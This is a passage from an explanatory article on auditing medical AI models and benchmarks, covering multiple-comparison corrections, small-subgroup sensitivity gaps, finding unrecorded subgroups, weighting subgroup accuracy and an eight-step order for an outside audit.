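For each model, the researchers compared 12 subgroups with a reference group, such as men with women. They did not correct for the number of comparisons, because the study was exploratory. With 12 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. Across the nine models' 108 comparisons, chance alone would produce about five significant differences in agreement with the radiologists' scores. The researchers found 15, so some are probably real. The most consistent pattern was that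 eight of the nine models agreed less well with the radiologists on patients aged 75 or over. But all the models were tested on the same patients, so a few odd cases in a small subgroup could have affected several models at once.

The verdict also depended on the measure. The winning model had no significant differences in agreement between subgroups, but its sensitivity gap exceeded 10 points in three subgroups. The runner-up had one significant difference in agreement and no such gaps. The 10-point limit is unreliable for small groups. About a third of the patients had moderate or severe disease, so the 31 Asian patients probably included about 11 such cases. If a model's true sensitivity were 80% for everyone, its measured sensitivity in a group of 11 would differ from 80% by more than 10 points nearly half the time.

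Auditors can correct for many comparisons by requiring stronger evidence for each. With 12 subgroups, the simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 12, which raises the number of patients needed to detect a 10-point drop from 290 to about 510. Stewart and colleagues used a method that needs less data. They simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the companies did not differ, noted the largest apparent difference in each, and flagged only requests where the real difference exceeded 95% of these. Auditors need even less data if they name a few important subgroups before looking at any results and treat everything else as a lead to follow up on new patients.

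### Attributes that nobody recorded

An auditor can't identify a subgroup from records that don't mention it. The most direct remedy is to label a random sample of cases by hand. If 2% of the cases belong to an unknown subgroup, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A radiologist may need only one case to notice a drain or an old scar, but measuring a model's performance on that subgroup will take many more.

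A search tool can help find topics missing from a benchmark made of questions. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents one that takes a description of a use, such as "programming in Go", and returns the most relevant questions from more than 20 collections. Changing "Python" to "Go" made the number of relevant questions drop sharply, so a good score for "programming" may mostly reflect Python. A hospital could search for questions about dialysis or pregnancy in the same way. The tool finds only topics that somebody thinks to search for, and a short list of results may mean that it missed some relevant questions.

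### From a detectable difference to one that matters

With enough cases, a test can detect a difference between almost any two groups of patients, but the difference may be harmless. With 200 retina photographs, the group test nearly always detected the difference when the patients were all women, but the grading model was slightly more accurate on women than on all patients together. Rabanser and colleagues also found that detectable differences can be harmless in other images.

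As with the mild and severe cases earlier, the auditor can estimate the effect of a change in the mix of patients by weighting each subgroup's accuracy by its share of the total. In the retina data, about 10% of the patients had other conditions, and the model was right on 84.3% of them and 87.0% of the rest. Koch and colleagues call this drop considerable, but if the share of these patients tripled to 30%, overall accuracy would fall only from about 86.7% to 86.2%. In their other experiment, on lymph node slides, a tumour detector's accuracy ranged from 75.9% to 92.6% across hospitals, so a change in each hospital's share of the slides could affect the score a great deal.

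This calculation assumes that accuracy within each subgroup stays the same, and that accuracy is the right measure of harm. But accuracy gives the same weight to grading a severe case of eye disease as healthy and to confusing two neighbouring grades. An auditor should repeat the calculation for the errors that would change a patient's treatment.

### An order for an outside audit

It makes sense to begin with the checks that need the least data, because they are cheap and can show where to look next.

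| Step | What the auditor needs | Raw images or text needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the claim, the patients it covers and the subgroups that matter | documentation | no |
| 2. Compare recorded variables across the split, by patient as well as by scan | one row per case, with patient number and side of the split | no |
| 3. Measure which attributes predict the label | the same table, with labels | no |
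| 4. Try to predict the label from file properties | original files | yes, in their original format |
| 5. Run a partition classifier and a group test, and measure detectability | images or text | yes |
| 6. Look for faulty or one-sided questions | each model's result on each question | only to review the flagged ones |
| 7. Measure performance in each subgroup and its effect on the score | predictions, labels and subgroups | only to find and label new subgroups |
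| 8. Repeat the important findings on new cases | new cases with reliable labels | yes |

Naming the subgroups at the start keeps the auditor from later choosing them based on their results. Skipping steps 2 to 5 is risky because a poor result for one subgroup in step 7 may come from wrong labels or a shortcut rather than from the patients' age or sex. If new cases are unavailable for step 8, the auditor can set aside half of the test cases at the start, though this leaves fewer for the search.

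Many benchmark makers keep their test cases secret to prevent models from training on them, and hospitals often can't share patients' records. Outsiders then depend on the makers for steps 4 and 5. For step 6, the makers could publish a table of which models got which cases right without revealing any question or patient. Land and Bikel's search for wrong answer keys needs only this table until somebody reviews the flagged cases. Jiang and colleagues have begun to collect such results in OpenEval, a public archive that covers more than 225,000 questions from 64 benchmarks. They also publish the questions, and argue that open data helps outsiders detect leakage. Their critics want to restrict plain-text test data because models may train on it.
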